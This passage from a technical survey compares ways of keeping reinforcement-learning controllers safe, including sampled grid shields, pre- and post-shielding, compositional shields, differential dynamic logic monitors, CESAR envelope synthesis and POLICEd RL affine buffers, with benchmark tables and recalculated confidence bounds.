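Brorholt and colleagues instead simulate a few starting states from each cell. They place $n$ evenly spaced points along each dimension, so a cell with $k$ dimensions has $n^k$ points, and record the cells in which the simulations end. For the random bounce, they use the worst case, in which the ball loses the most speed. This method can miss transitions. Suppose the motion stretches a one-dimensional cell to three times its width. Samples at the two ends land in the first and third of the cells it now covers, so the method misses the second unless it also samples the middle. If the missed cell is unsafe, the shield may allow an action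 that leads there.

The team measured how often this happens by drawing 100 million random states of the ball and checking whether their successors were among the recorded transitions. With three points per dimension and cells no wider than 1 unit, more than 99% of the successors were. Adding points improved accuracy more than shrinking the cells did. The remaining errors matter because a single missed transition can leave in place a cell that the game should have deleted.

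They compared the sampled shields with rigorous ones from JuliaReach, a reachability tool:

| Cell width | Method | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Sampling, $n=2$ | 1 min 50 s | unsafe run found |
| 0.02 | Sampling, $n=4$ | 2 min 14 s | no unsafe run found |
| 0.01 | Sampling, $n=2$ | 16 min 49 s | no unsafe run found |
| 0.01 | Sampling, $n=4$ | 19 min | no unsafe run found |
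| 0.01 | Sampling, $n=16$ | 56 min 32 s | no unsafe run found |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, steps of 0.002 s | 24 h 30 min | no safe strategy from the start |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, steps of 0.001 s | 41 h 5 min | safe by construction |

The grid with a cell width of 0.01 has 3.6 million cells and two actions, so JuliaReach needed 7.2 million reachability computations. Each took about 20 milliseconds, which is fast for a rigorous method, but the total was 41 hours. With twice the time step, the computed reachable sets were so large that a day of computing produced no safe strategy. The ball's motion in flight is linear, which favours JuliaReach, so the difference would probably be larger for a nonlinear system.

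The two approaches produced similar shields, though the rigorous one was slightly more cautious. This agreement supports the sampled shield for the ball, but larger systems usually have no rigorous shield to compare with.

### What a million safe episodes show

Brorholt and colleagues tested each sampled shield by letting an agent choose at random among the allowed actions for a million episodes. If none of $N$ episodes fails, the upper bound on the failure probability is $1 - \beta^{1/N}$, which is about 5.3 in a million here, with $\beta = 0.005$ for a two-sided 99% interval. This agrees with the results they report for their other systems, which are at least 99.9995% safe. For the ball, however, they report 99.9999%, or at most 1 unsafe episode in a million. That figure would require about 5 million episodes without a failure, so the stated test supports only 99.9995%.

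This bound is more reassuring for long episodes than for short ones. The ball's episodes last two minutes, so 5.3 failures per million episodes allows one failure in about 260 days of continuous play. The paper measures a power converter's performance over 120 microseconds. If the safety test used episodes of that length, a million of them cover two minutes of operation, and the bound allows a failure about every 23 seconds.

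The bound also applies only to the random agent. Brorholt and colleagues chose a random agent because a trained policy may have learned to avoid danger and would then hardly test the shield. But a trained policy can also test the shield more severely. Each hit is penalized, so a good policy for the ball waits as long as the shield permits and spends much of its time near the edge of the safe set. A random agent hits more often than necessary and may rarely come near that edge. Engineers should therefore also test the shield with the policy they intend to use.

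The converter turns 10 volts into 15 by alternately storing energy in a coil and releasing it. The output must stay within half a volt of the target, with as little switching as possible. With a cell width of 0.05 and two points per dimension, the method found a shield in 41 seconds. With three or four points, it found no safe strategy from the starting state. The first shield passed the million test episodes, even though it existed only because the program had missed some transitions. It may still be safe, since large cells exaggerate what the opponent can do, but the game gives no reason to think it is. With a cell width of 0.01, and therefore 7 million cells, the method found a shield with two, three or four points per dimension. The computation with four points took 79 minutes.

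In the oil pump case, a pump fills a tank from which a machine draws oil in a pattern that repeats every 20 seconds, with random variation. The tank must neither overflow nor run low, and the volume should stay small to reduce wear. Once the pump is off, it has to stay off for two seconds, so well before the tank is low, the shield must sometimes forbid turning the pump off. With 1.1 million cells and four points per dimension, the computation took 5 hours and 23 minutes, the longest of all the cases. None of the million test episodes was unsafe.

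Some newer methods aim to recover a guarantee from samples. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) combines samples with a bound on how much one step can magnify small differences (the Lipschitz constant). This gives a finite model that is correct with a stated confidence, even for a black-box simulator. *DARSY* (2026), a software tool, also builds its finite model from sampled transitions. However, the ball has no finite Lipschitz constant, because when two balls start almost together, only one of them may have bounced by the next decision.

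### Shielding during training or after it

Engineers can apply a shield during training, which Brorholt and colleagues call pre-shielding, or only afterwards, which they call post-shielding. In pre-shielding, the learner chooses only among safe actions, so it looks for the best policy that the shield permits. In post-shielding, the learner trains without the shield, which then replaces any unsafe actions the finished policy chooses.

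They compared the two in cruise control, where a car must follow another as closely as possible without hitting it. When a post-shield replaces an action, several safe ones may be available, so the team also tried different rules for choosing the replacement:

| Shield and replacement rule | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| During training | 6,912 | not applicable |
| After training, random safe action | 11,371 | 13.50 |
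| After training, action with the lowest expected cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| After training, action that minimises interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| After training, safe action the learner rates highest | 11,493 | 14.55 |

Shielding during training reduced the cost by 39% compared with random replacement. The best replacement rule reduced it by only 5%, and the shield intervened more often under that rule. The likely reason is that a policy trained without the shield relies on actions that the shield forbids. Once the shield replaces some of those actions, the policy's later actions no longer work well, and choosing a better replacement cannot fix them.

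The team also trained policies without a shield, with penalties of 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 for each violation. Small penalties gave the lowest costs of all, but the policies were unsafe. Larger penalties reduced violations but did not rule them out, and constrained training has the same limitation.

Könighofer and colleagues use the two terms slightly differently. Their pre-shield gives the learner a list of safe actions, their post-shield overwrites the learner's choice, and either can operate during training. Pre-shields are easy to add to common algorithms such as PPO, which have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions. Post-shields work with any algorithm, but the learner may credit the reward to an action that the machine never took, so Könighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the action that the shield chose. They also point out that an algorithm that converges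 on ordinary Markov decision processes still converges under a shield, provided the shield does not change over time.

The shield must exist before shielded training starts, so the engineers need a model or simulator that covers everything relevant to safety.

### Uppaal Coshy and smaller tables

*UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) turns the method into a tool. The user describes the machine in Uppaal's modelling language, states what must never happen, and gives a range and a number of cells for each variable. The tool simulates the model, solves the game to produce a shield, and passes the shield to Uppaal Stratego for training. The time between decisions may vary.

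This convenience introduces new ways to miss a transition. The 2023 program sampled random effects systematically, but Coshy draws them at random and repeats each simulation a chosen number of times, so it can miss rare outcomes. By default, Coshy reports an error when the state leaves the grid, but the user can instead declare everything outside the grid safe, and the shield then offers no protection there. Variables that the user leaves out of the grid keep their initial values in every simulation. This is harmless for a cost counter, but the shield can be unsafe if an omitted variable affects the motion.

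A table with a million entries is also awkward to store on a small embedded computer. Neighbouring cells often allow the same actions, so the team wrote an algorithm, CAAP, that merges them into larger boxes. It starts from one cell and extends it in one direction at a time. An extension is valid only if all the cells in the new box allow the same actions, the box overlaps no finished box, and whatever it leaves of an old region is still a single box. The program then arranges the boxes in a decision tree, which finds the box for a state through comparisons such as "is the speed below 3?".

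| System | Cells | Boxes after merging | Time to compute the shield | Time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 2,972 | 218 s | 53 s |
| Converter | 136,800 | 571 | 1,430 s | 21 s |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 60 | 82 s | 1.5 s |
| Water tank | 168 | 24 | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |

Half of the ball's cells represent a ball that has already stopped, and these are easy to merge. Excluding them, the reduction is still more than 200-fold. The compressed shield allows the same actions as the original in every state, so compression neither weakens it nor repairs missed transitions.

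With the compressed shield, a learned policy for the ball needed about 35 hits in two minutes. None of 10,000 test runs was unsafe, so the failure probability is at most 0.053% with 99% confidence. A policy trained only to minimize hits never hit the ball and lost it in all 10,000 runs. For the shields in the table, the paper reports at least 99.47% safety, also from 10,000 runs without a failure. The same calculation gives 99.947%, so the paper's figure is probably missing a 9.

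### Better coordinates for the grid

Merging makes the finished table smaller, but the program first has to compute all the cells. With $b$ cells and $n$ sample points per variable, $k$ variables and $|A|$ actions, it needs

$$|A|\,(b\,n)^k$$

simulations. With 100 cells and four points per variable, that is 160,000 per action for two variables and about 4 quadrillion for six. For the 24 joint variables of Solo-12, even two cells and two points for each would require about 280 trillion simulations per action.

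A better choice of coordinates can reduce the number of cells. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a point that circles an obstacle. The point never touches the obstacle, but a coarse square grid cannot show this. Each cell contains some states that move to a cell closer to the obstacle, so deleting the unsafe cells leads to the deletion of all the others. In polar coordinates, the distance from the centre is a separate variable that never changes, so no more cells are deleted after the initial unsafe ones.

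For a transformation $f$ from the original states to the new ones, the program finds the successors of a new state $t$ under action $a$ by converting back, simulating and converting forward again:

$$\delta_{\text{new}}(t,a) = f\big(\delta(f^{-1}(t),a)\big).$$

If this computation includes every successor, a shield in the new coordinates is also safe in the original ones. The experiments still used sampling, so they do not meet that condition.

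For the bouncing ball, replacing height with mechanical energy cut the number of cells from 520,000 to 650 and the computing time from 19 minutes to 1.3 seconds. Mechanical energy stays constant in flight and falls only at a bounce. Energy and velocity together determine the height, but energy and height do not determine whether the ball is rising or falling. When the grid used energy and height, the method deleted every cell.

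In a satellite model with several obstacles, polar coordinates reduced the grid from 176,400 cells to 27,300 and improved the policy. A learner without a shield collected an average reward of 1.12, one with the original shield 0.79, and one with the new shield 1.50. The original grid marked a large safe area around the central obstacle as unsafe, which kept the learner out of useful places.

No such conserved quantity was available for a pole balanced on a cart. The team ran three rounds of deletion on a coarse grid, fitted a curve to the resulting rough boundary, and measured the pole's angular velocity relative to that curve. This reduced the grid only from 900 cells to 400. The team matched the grids in all three examples by eye, so the savings are approximate. A transformation also leaves the exponent $k$ unchanged unless it makes a variable unnecessary.

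### One small shield per component

If a system consists of several machines, each can have its own shield with only a few variables. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, test this on a line of cars in which each must stay less than 200 metres behind the car in front without hitting it. A single shield for three cars was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. With the maximum distance lowered to 50 metres, the single shield took 78 minutes to compute, while a separate shield for each car took 3 seconds. For ten cars and the original 200-metre limit, they computed one car's shield in 6.5 seconds and reused it for the others.

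When each car has a separate shield, it must be clear which shield prevents which collision. A car can avoid hitting the car in front, but it can't stop the car behind from hitting it. In the model, a collision stops both cars, and the damaged car can no longer control its distance to the car in front. A car that could be hit from behind therefore has no safe strategy on its own. The solution is to build each car's shield on the assumption that the car behind will not hit it, which that car's own shield guarantees. These assumptions must follow a fixed order, starting with a car whose shield needs no such assumption, because otherwise two shields could each depend on a guarantee that neither provides.

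The designers have to supply these guarantees by hand. For the cars they are obvious. In a second example, a chemical plant with ten connected tanks, the designers had to specify that no tank would run empty, although the original requirement covered only two of them. The shields then took less than a second to compute.

The shields reduce performance somewhat. Without them, the best policy from a standard multi-agent learning method reached a cost of 16,854 on the ten cars, compared with 26,435 for the shielded policies. It achieved this lower cost by driving very close to the car in front, at the risk of a crash.

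Independent shields also forbid some actions that would be safe with coordination. Suppose two robots may each enter a narrow passage, but not both at once. Without an agreement, neither shield can allow its robot to enter. In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) check a whole set of promises together instead of in a fixed order. Two agents can then rely on each other, and the learner picks whichever verified set earns the most reward. Their method starts from a finite model that captures the environment exactly. Building such a model for a machine with impacts again requires finding out where each action can lead from every cell.

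## Run-time monitors derived from hybrid-system proofs

The rigorous shield for the bouncing ball took 41 hours to compute because the program had to work out where each action leads from each of 3.6 million cells. A proof can cover all states at once if it treats positions, speeds and braking rates as symbols instead of numbers. Engineers can then turn the proof into a short arithmetic test that runs alongside a learned controller.

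### Programs that contain differential equations

André Platzer developed differential dynamic logic, or dL, for proofs about hybrid systems. It describes a system as a hybrid program built from these parts:

| Program | Effect |
|---|---|
| $x := e$ | gives $x$ the value of $e$ |
| $x := *$ | gives $x$ any real value |
| $?Q$ | continues only if $Q$ is true |
| $\{x' = f(x)\ \&\ Q\}$ | follows the differential equation for any length of time while $Q$ stays true |
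| $\alpha\,;\beta$ | runs $\alpha$, then $\beta$ |
| $\alpha \cup \beta$ | runs either $\alpha$ or $\beta$ |
| $\alpha^*$ | repeats $\alpha$ any number of times |

The formula $[\alpha]\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds after every run of $\alpha$, and $\langle\alpha\rangle\varphi$ means that it holds after at least one.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use a train as their introductory example. The train is at position $x$ with speed $v$ and must not pass the point $e$. At least once every $T$ seconds, its controller chooses between braking at rate $B$ and accelerating at rate $A$:

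$$\text{Ctrl} \equiv (a := -B)\ \cup\ \Big(?\big(x + vT + \tfrac{AT^2}{2} + \tfrac{(v+AT)^2}{2B} \le e\big);\ a := A\Big)$$

$$\text{Plant} \equiv t := 0;\ \{x' = v,\ v' = a,\ t' = 1\ \&\ t \le T \wedge v \ge 0\}$$

For positive $A$, $B$ and $T$, the safety claim is

$$x + \frac{v^2}{2B} \le e \ \rightarrow\ [(\text{Ctrl};\text{Plant})^*]\ x \le e.$$

Since the loop can run any number of times, the proof needs a loop invariant, a condition $J$ that every round preserves. Here $J$ is the starting condition itself, $x + v^2/2B \le e$, which means that the train can still stop in time. It holds at the start, and it implies $x \le e$. The remaining proof obligation is

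$$J \rightarrow [\text{Ctrl};\text{Plant}]\,J.$$

While the train brakes, $x + v^2/2B$ stays constant, so $J$ stays true. While it accelerates, this quantity grows at the rate $v(1 + A/B)$, so it is largest at the end of the round. The test in Ctrl allows acceleration only if $J$ will still hold at that point.

The plant may run for any duration up to $T$, so the proof also covers the states between decisions. The proof holds for all positive values of the constants. With $B = 1$, $A = 0.5$ and $T = 1$, a train travelling at 20 m/s needs 200 metres to stop and may accelerate only if $e$ is at least 230.4 metres away.

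A reset is an assignment, and the proof rule for assignments substitutes the new value into the condition. For the sliding mass and the paddle, requiring $v \le 4$ after the reset $v := 0.8v + 1.5$ means requiring $0.8v + 1.5 \le 4$ before the reset, which gives the earlier limit of 3.125 m/s. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL, checks each step of such a proof.

### From a proof to a monitor

The proof concerns the program Ctrl, but a neural network will drive the train, and the physical train may not behave like Plant. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive tests that detect both kinds of mismatch. Their example is a tank with water level $x$ and maximum level $m$. At least every $\varepsilon$ seconds, a controller chooses the flow $f$ into the tank, where negative values drain it. If a plus sign marks the values after one round, the full test is

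$$-1 \le f^+ \le \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon}\ \wedge\ x^+ = x + f^+t^+\ \wedge\ x \ge 0\ \wedge\ x^+ \ge 0\ \wedge\ 0 \le t^+ \le \varepsilon.$$

The condition on $f^+$ is the main part of the controller monitor, which checks the chosen action before it reaches the valves. If the action fails this check, a fail-safe action replaces it. The whole formula is the model monitor, which also checks afterwards whether the level changed as the model predicts. If the system starts in a permitted state and every pair of consecutive measurements passes the model monitor, all the measured states are safe.

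To derive the test, the prover starts from $\langle\alpha\rangle(x = x^+ \wedge f = f^+ \wedge t = t^+)$, which means that some run of the model leads from the old values to the new ones. It then eliminates the program step by step, replacing the differential equation with its solution and removing the remaining quantifiers until only arithmetic is left. This heavy computation happens in advance, so at run time the computer only inserts numbers, using intervals to allow for rounding.

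Monitoring the loop invariant would be simpler but too late, because the tank's invariant, $0 \le x \le m$, fails only once the tank has overflowed.

An exact model would cause constant false alarms, because no real sensor reports exactly $x + f^+t^+$. Mitsch and Platzer therefore include sensor error, flow disturbance and clock drift in the model. Suppose a 100-litre tank holds 99.6 litres and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 seconds. The exact model permits an inflow of up to 0.8 litres per second. If the sensor may be wrong by up to 0.1 litres, the flow may be up to 10% too strong and the clock may run up to 10% slow, the limit drops to 0.49 litres per second.

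The model monitor detects a deviation only after it has happened. A third test, the prediction monitor, checks in advance that no deviation within a stated bound can violate the invariant before the next decision. Without such a bound, no monitor can guarantee safety between measurements.

This delay matters most at impacts. If the paddle returns more speed than the model predicts, the mass can pass every check until it leaves above its speed limit, and the model monitor detects the violation only after it has occurred. To prevent this, the model has to include the uncertainty in the reset. If it lets the paddle return any fraction of the impact speed up to 0.85, instead of exactly 0.8, the highest impact speed proved safe falls to 2.94 m/s.

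Mitsch and Platzer derived monitors for a water tank, cruise control, a speed-limit system, the European Train Control System and a ground robot. The safety proofs ranged from 38 steps for the tank to 3,350 for the robot. All of these systems avoid contact, so they do not test the method on impacts. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes VeriPhy, a later project that extends the chain of proofs to the executable program, including its interval arithmetic.

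### Learning inside the proof and outside it

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) lists three uses for such a formula: checking a controller at run time, restricting a learner during training, and verifying a finished network before use. For the second use, Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, introduced justified speculative control (JSC). At each step:

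1. The model monitor checks whether the last observed motion fits the model.
2. If it does, the learner chooses among the actions that pass the controller monitor.
3. If it does not, the learner may choose any action.
4. The learner observes the result and updates its policy.

Fulton and Platzer prove that if the model describes the environment accurately, every state the learner visits is safe, even during training. This holds for any reinforcement learning algorithm. The guarantee extends to the policy extracted after training if engineers also supply a fallback policy known to be safe.

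A proof guarantees safety only while its model fits the real system. Fulton and Platzer argue that when the model stops fitting, the learner may therefore take actions that were not proved safe. Mitsch and Platzer's monitors switch to a fail-safe action instead, which is sometimes clearly better. For example, a train on slippery rails slows less than its model predicts, so the model monitor's check fails. JSC would then let the learner accelerate, although braking is still the safest choice.

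They tested JSC on a simulated car that follows another. The learner used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each state. After training, they ran each policy from 12,848 starting states, leaving out those from which a crash was unavoidable:

| Training steps | Method | Crashed | Fell behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | JSC | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
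| 1,000 | Q-learning alone | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| 10,000 | JSC | 0 | 12,538 | 310 |
| 10,000 | Q-learning alone | 10,462 | 2,291 | 95 |
| 100,000 | JSC | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| 100,000 | Q-learning alone | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The monitor prevented every crash, as the theorem predicts. But even after 100,000 steps, the JSC policy fell behind and lost the car ahead from 96% of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer write that JSC falls behind less often than ordinary Q-learning, but in their table it falls behind more than five times as often. In their model, the car is always allowed to widen the gap, so a poor policy can stay safe by doing little else. JSC did follow steadily from more starting states than Q-learning, but Q-learning is a weak baseline because it still crashed from 82% of starting states after the longest training.

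In a second experiment, the simulator shifted the car's relative position by 2 units in 5% of steps, a change the model does not allow for. The JSC policies crashed from between 3 and 7 starting states, compared with more than 10,500 for Q-learning alone. A variant of JSC rewards the learner for returning to states that fit the model. At a perturbation rate of 50%, it reduced crashes from 41 to 34, a difference that could be due to chance.

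### Control envelopes and their synthesis

A monitor that permitted only braking would be safe, but the train would never reach its destination. Engineers therefore want a control envelope that permits as many actions as a proof allows. The train program is such an envelope because it allows either action whenever both are safe. An engineer can also narrow an envelope to a single deterministic controller, and the proof still applies. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) does this for self-driving cars.

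Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023), in *CESAR*, automate the search for an envelope. The engineer writes the possible actions, the differential equations and the safety condition, but leaves the invariant and the tests before each action blank. Filling the blanks is a game in which the controller picks actions and the environment decides when the controller may act again. The best invariant contains every state from which the controller can win forever. A formula for it exists, but it contains a loop that a program cannot simply evaluate, so the CESAR algorithm approximates it from the safe side:

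1. Find the states from which repeating one action forever is safe. For the train, that action is braking, and the result is the invariant $J$ (with a strict inequality).
2. For each action, find the states from which one round keeps the system in those states. For acceleration, this gives the test in Ctrl.
3. If the result may be too cautious, allow the controller one more change of action before it settles on one, and repeat.

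One of their examples needs the third step. A robot in an L-shaped corridor can move left or down at constant speed. It can safely move down forever in the vertical part, but in the horizontal part it must move left and then turn down before it reaches a dead end. One change of action is enough if the robot travels less than the corridor's width between decisions. Otherwise it may overshoot the turn, and only the vertical part is safe.

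CESAR solved all eight benchmark problems in 14 to 49 seconds each, and KeYmaera X confirmed every solution. Six of the envelopes were optimal, although the team tested optimality by hand. The other two problems have differential equations without a usable exact solution. Unlike the shields built from a finite grid, these envelopes cover unbounded spaces and leave constants such as the braking rate as symbols.

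CESAR's fallback plans always end in one action repeated forever, which fails for a vehicle that must keep turning on a closed track. CESAR also requires a fixed program layout. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) removes both restrictions. Its method gives each part of the program a formula for the states from which the controller can still win the rest of the game. It computes these formulas backward from the goal, much as Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does with grid values. At a loop, it guesses an invariant, computes the formulas inside the loop and then checks the guess. At run time, the controller may take any action that leads to a state satisfying the next formula.

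They compared the method with CESAR and with NYCS, a tool that requires numerical values for all constants. Neither could solve these five new problems:

| Problem | New difficulty | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Train with event-triggered control | the controller also chooses when to act | 23 s |
| Endless track | the vehicle must change direction infinitely often | 233 s |
| Surgical robot | nonlinear control with a continuous range of inputs | 168 s |
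| Highway driving | the car ahead may brake at the worst moment | 91 s |
| Robot with a goal | it must arrive as well as stay safe | 21 s |

In the first problem, a careless model can make a proof worthless. If the controller chooses when to act, it can "win" by acting infinitely often before the train reaches $e$ (Zeno behaviour). The team's model therefore requires time to advance by at least one unit in each round of the outer loop.

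On the eight older problems, the new method took 12 to 311 seconds, about as long as CESAR. The third test used 25 random obstacle courses for a quadcopter, with numerical values for all constants. NYCS solved all 25, while the new method solved 17 and timed out after 20 minutes on the rest. Symbolic proofs are therefore most useful when one result must cover many machines or an unbounded space.

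### Models, invariants and perception

Automatic synthesis still requires someone to write the model, and an overly cautious model makes the monitor overly cautious too. Feng and colleagues address this with envelopes that loosen as measurements reduce uncertainty about the system. In one example, a train's actual acceleration is $\theta u + \varphi$, where $u$ is the command and $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown. The proof uses a lower bound $\underline\theta$ and an upper bound on $\theta$, and an upper bound $\bar\varphi$ on $\varphi$. The upper bound on $\theta$ limits how much a command can speed the train up before the next decision. The other two bounds guarantee a braking rate of $\underline\theta B - \bar\varphi$ when the command is $-B$. If $B = 1$ and initially $\underline\theta = 0.6$ and $\bar\varphi = 0.1$, the guaranteed rate is 0.5 m/s², so the train needs 400 metres to stop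 from 20 m/s. If measurements improve the bounds to 0.9 and 0.02, it needs 227 metres.

To estimate $\theta$, the train compares its measured acceleration under different commands. Better bounds on $\theta$ may add states to the safe set but never remove them, so an update cannot make the train's current state unsafe under the proof. The same framework handles an unknown track slope if the designer sets a bound on how fast the slope can change along the track. An estimate made at one place then becomes less precise as the train moves on.

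Because the measurements are noisy, the guarantee holds only with a stated probability. It also assumes that the noise is Gaussian with a known spread and that the acceleration is a linear function of the command. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) goes further by changing the equations, the controller and the proof together when the first model turns out to be wrong.

Finding invariants is a second obstacle. CESAR can do it for small problems, but it relies on quantifier elimination, whose running time can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the formula. Simplifying formulas along the way cut one benchmark from more than 20 minutes to 26 seconds, but the worst-case growth remains. In their 2025 work, Kabra and colleagues chose examples with simple dynamics to avoid this bottleneck. A walking robot with 24 joint variables and many contact combinations is far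 more complex than anything in these benchmarks. Advocates reply that an envelope needs to describe only what matters for safety, however complicated the controller is. That works for a train, whose safety depends on position, speed and braking, but it helps less with a legged robot, because almost every joint can affect whether it falls.

The proof does not cover perception. Fulton and Platzer assume that the learner observes the complete state, and *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that their monitors work on symbolic states, such as positions and speeds, so a camera image would first have to be converted into these values. Mitsch and Platzer's margins cover sensor error with a known bound, but the error of a vision system that overlooks an obstacle has no such bound.

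Suppose a train's limit is 210 metres ahead, but its sensors report 260 metres. When the train is travelling at 20 m/s, the controller monitor permits one second of acceleration. The train then brakes as the proof requires and passes the true limit at 6.4 m/s. The model monitor raises no alarm, because the train moves exactly as the model predicts.

The proof covers a network only while the monitor is running. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) instead checks the trained network itself against the envelope.

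## Changing the policy's own structure: affine regions and hysteresis

Engineers can build protection into the policy itself instead of running a monitor beside the network. They can make the policy affine (linear plus a constant) near the edge of the constraint set, so that tests at a few points cover a whole region. They can also give the controller one bit of memory, so that small measurement errors cannot trap it between two routes around an obstacle.

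### A buffer in which the policy is affine

*POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) trains policies for a black-box system with a single affine constraint $Cx \le d$, which may limit one state variable or a weighted sum of several. The method places a buffer just inside the limit, made up of the states with $d - r \le Cx \le d$ for some width $r$. On a smooth system, the state must cross this buffer to break the constraint, and it cannot do so if $C\dot x \le 0$ everywhere in the buffer.

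An ordinary network can behave differently at every point of the buffer, so testing a few points would prove little. The method therefore makes the network affine throughout the buffer, using POLICE, an algorithm that Balestriero and LeCun published in 2023. In a network of ReLU units, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs zero if the result is negative. The network's output bends only where one of these results changes sign. POLICE shifts the constants in each layer so that each unit's result has the same sign at all corners of the buffer. The result then keeps that sign throughout the buffer, so the network is affine there. Outside the buffer, it can still bend. After training, the shifts become part of the stored constants, so the finished policy runs as fast as any network of its size.

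The machine itself need not be affine, but the method needs a bound $\varepsilon$ on how far it departs from that. Let $f(x,u)$ be the true velocity of the state. The bound is valid if some affine model satisfies

$$|\,C f(x,u) - C(Ax + Bu + c)\,| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{for every state in the buffer and every available input}.$$

Engineers estimate $\varepsilon$ by sampling the system in the buffer and fitting an affine model to the samples. They then test the trained policy $\pi$ at each corner $v$ of the buffer:

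$$C f(v,\pi(v)) \le -2\varepsilon.$$

The margin is $2\varepsilon$ because the proof goes from the true system to the affine model and back, and each step can change the rate of $Cx$ by up to $\varepsilon$. At each corner, this rate is at most $-2\varepsilon$ in the true system, so it is at most $-\varepsilon$ in the model. The policy and the model are both affine in the buffer, so the model's rate at any state there is a weighted average of its rates at the corners and is also at most $-\varepsilon$. The true rate is at most $\varepsilon$ higher, so it is never positive.

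Suppose a boat must not drift more than 10 metres downstream, where there is a weir, and the buffer runs from 9 to 10 metres. The motor sets the boat's speed through the water. The current is 0.3 m/s at both ends of the buffer and rises smoothly to 0.5 m/s in the middle. The best affine model of this current is a constant 0.4 m/s, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The boat must therefore move upstream at 0.2 m/s or more at both ends of the buffer, which requires an upstream speed through the water of at least 0.5 m/s. An affine policy that sets at least this speed at both ends also does so in the middle, where the boat at worst stands still.

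If the river had only one dimension, the boat would be safe as long as it moved upstream at the 10-metre mark. The margin is needed when the river has width, because the limit is then a line from bank to bank and all the buffer's corners lie at the banks. Suppose the current is 0.3 m/s at the banks and 0.5 m/s in midstream. Engineers who sample only near the banks would set $\varepsilon$ to zero and accept a motor speed of 0.3 m/s. The policy would pass the test at every corner, but in midstream the boat would drift over the limit at 0.2 m/s.

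If a controller acts only at intervals, the system could also cross the whole buffer in one step. Bouvier and colleagues therefore require the buffer to be at least as wide as the farthest the system can move towards the limit in one step. If the boat can approach the limit at up to 1.5 m/s and its controller acts every half second, the buffer must be at least 0.75 metres wide.

Girard and Martin (2011), in *Synthesis for Constrained Nonlinear Systems using Hybridization and Robust Controllers on Simplices*, had already combined affine controllers with bounded errors. They divide the state space into simplices (triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts), approximate the dynamics in each by an affine system with a disturbance, and design a controller for each simplex. POLICEd RL uses a single region, trains the policy by reinforcement learning, and needs samples instead of equations.

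### Results on a pole and a robot arm

Bouvier and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated pole balanced on a cart. While the pole leans between 0.1 and 0.2 radians to one side, its angular velocity must not become positive, meaning it must not start to fall further. Sampling gave a minimum buffer width of 1.03 rad/s and $\varepsilon \approx 0.7$. Training alternated between ordinary practice and single steps from the buffer's corners, with a penalty for each corner that failed the test. The policy with the affine region passed at every corner after 1,180 episodes. A standard PPO policy with the same training and penalties never satisfied the condition across the whole buffer.

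The guarantee does not cover a pole that falls from upright, because the pole reaches 0.1 radians with a positive angular velocity and has therefore already broken the constraint. The buffer also leaves out the ends of the cart's track because the simulated state changes abruptly there, so the method avoids this discrete event without handling it.

The second test was a simulated arm with seven joints that had to reach a target without crossing a forbidden surface. The team ran each finished policy 500 times:

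| Method | Reached the target | Reached it without a violation | Runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine region and penalties | 93.4% | 93.4% | 100% |
| Affine region, no penalties | 48.0% | 41.6% | 41.6% |
| TD3 (standard reinforcement learning) with penalties | 75.8% | 12.0% | 28.4% |
| TD3 without penalties | 99.8% | 48.8% | 53.4% |
| CPO (limit on expected cost) | 2.0% | 2.0% | 89.9% |
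| PPO-Barrier (learned barrier function) | 100% | 86.2% | 86.2% |

An affine region makes a policy's safety easy to test but does not guarantee it, as the second row shows. Training still has to find a policy that passes. Bouvier and colleagues report a 40% lead in runs that reach the target without a violation, but the lead over PPO-Barrier is only about seven percentage points. The 500 runs alone can only bound the violation probability at 0.6% with 95% confidence, so any stronger claim depends on the theorem and its value of $\varepsilon$.

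Training may also fail to find a policy that passes, though Bouvier (2024) reports in *An Overview of "POLICEd RL"* that this did not happen in the team's experiments. A linear program can check in advance whether any affine policy would pass, but this requires a fitted model, not just the value of $\varepsilon$. The number of corners also grows quickly with dimension. A box in $n$ dimensions has $2^n$ corners, which is 16 for the pole, 1,024 for ten state variables, and nearly 17 million for the 24 joint variables of a small four-legged robot.

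### Limits on position when the input is a force

The boat's motor sets its speed directly, but most machines apply forces, which change the acceleration. The rate of change of position then does not contain the input, so the policy cannot influence the corner test. The distance to a wall failed as a barrier function for the same reason.

Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024), in *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems*, solve this with a buffer that also limits speed. Let $y$ be the constrained quantity, with limit $y_{\max}$. The buffer starts at $y_{\min}$ and accepts speeds of up to $\dot y_{\max}$ there. Nearer the limit, the permitted speed falls in a straight line to zero:

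$$\dot y \le \beta\,(y_{\max} - y), \qquad \beta = \frac{\dot y_{\max}}{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}.$$

The policy is again affine in the buffer, and its corners must now satisfy

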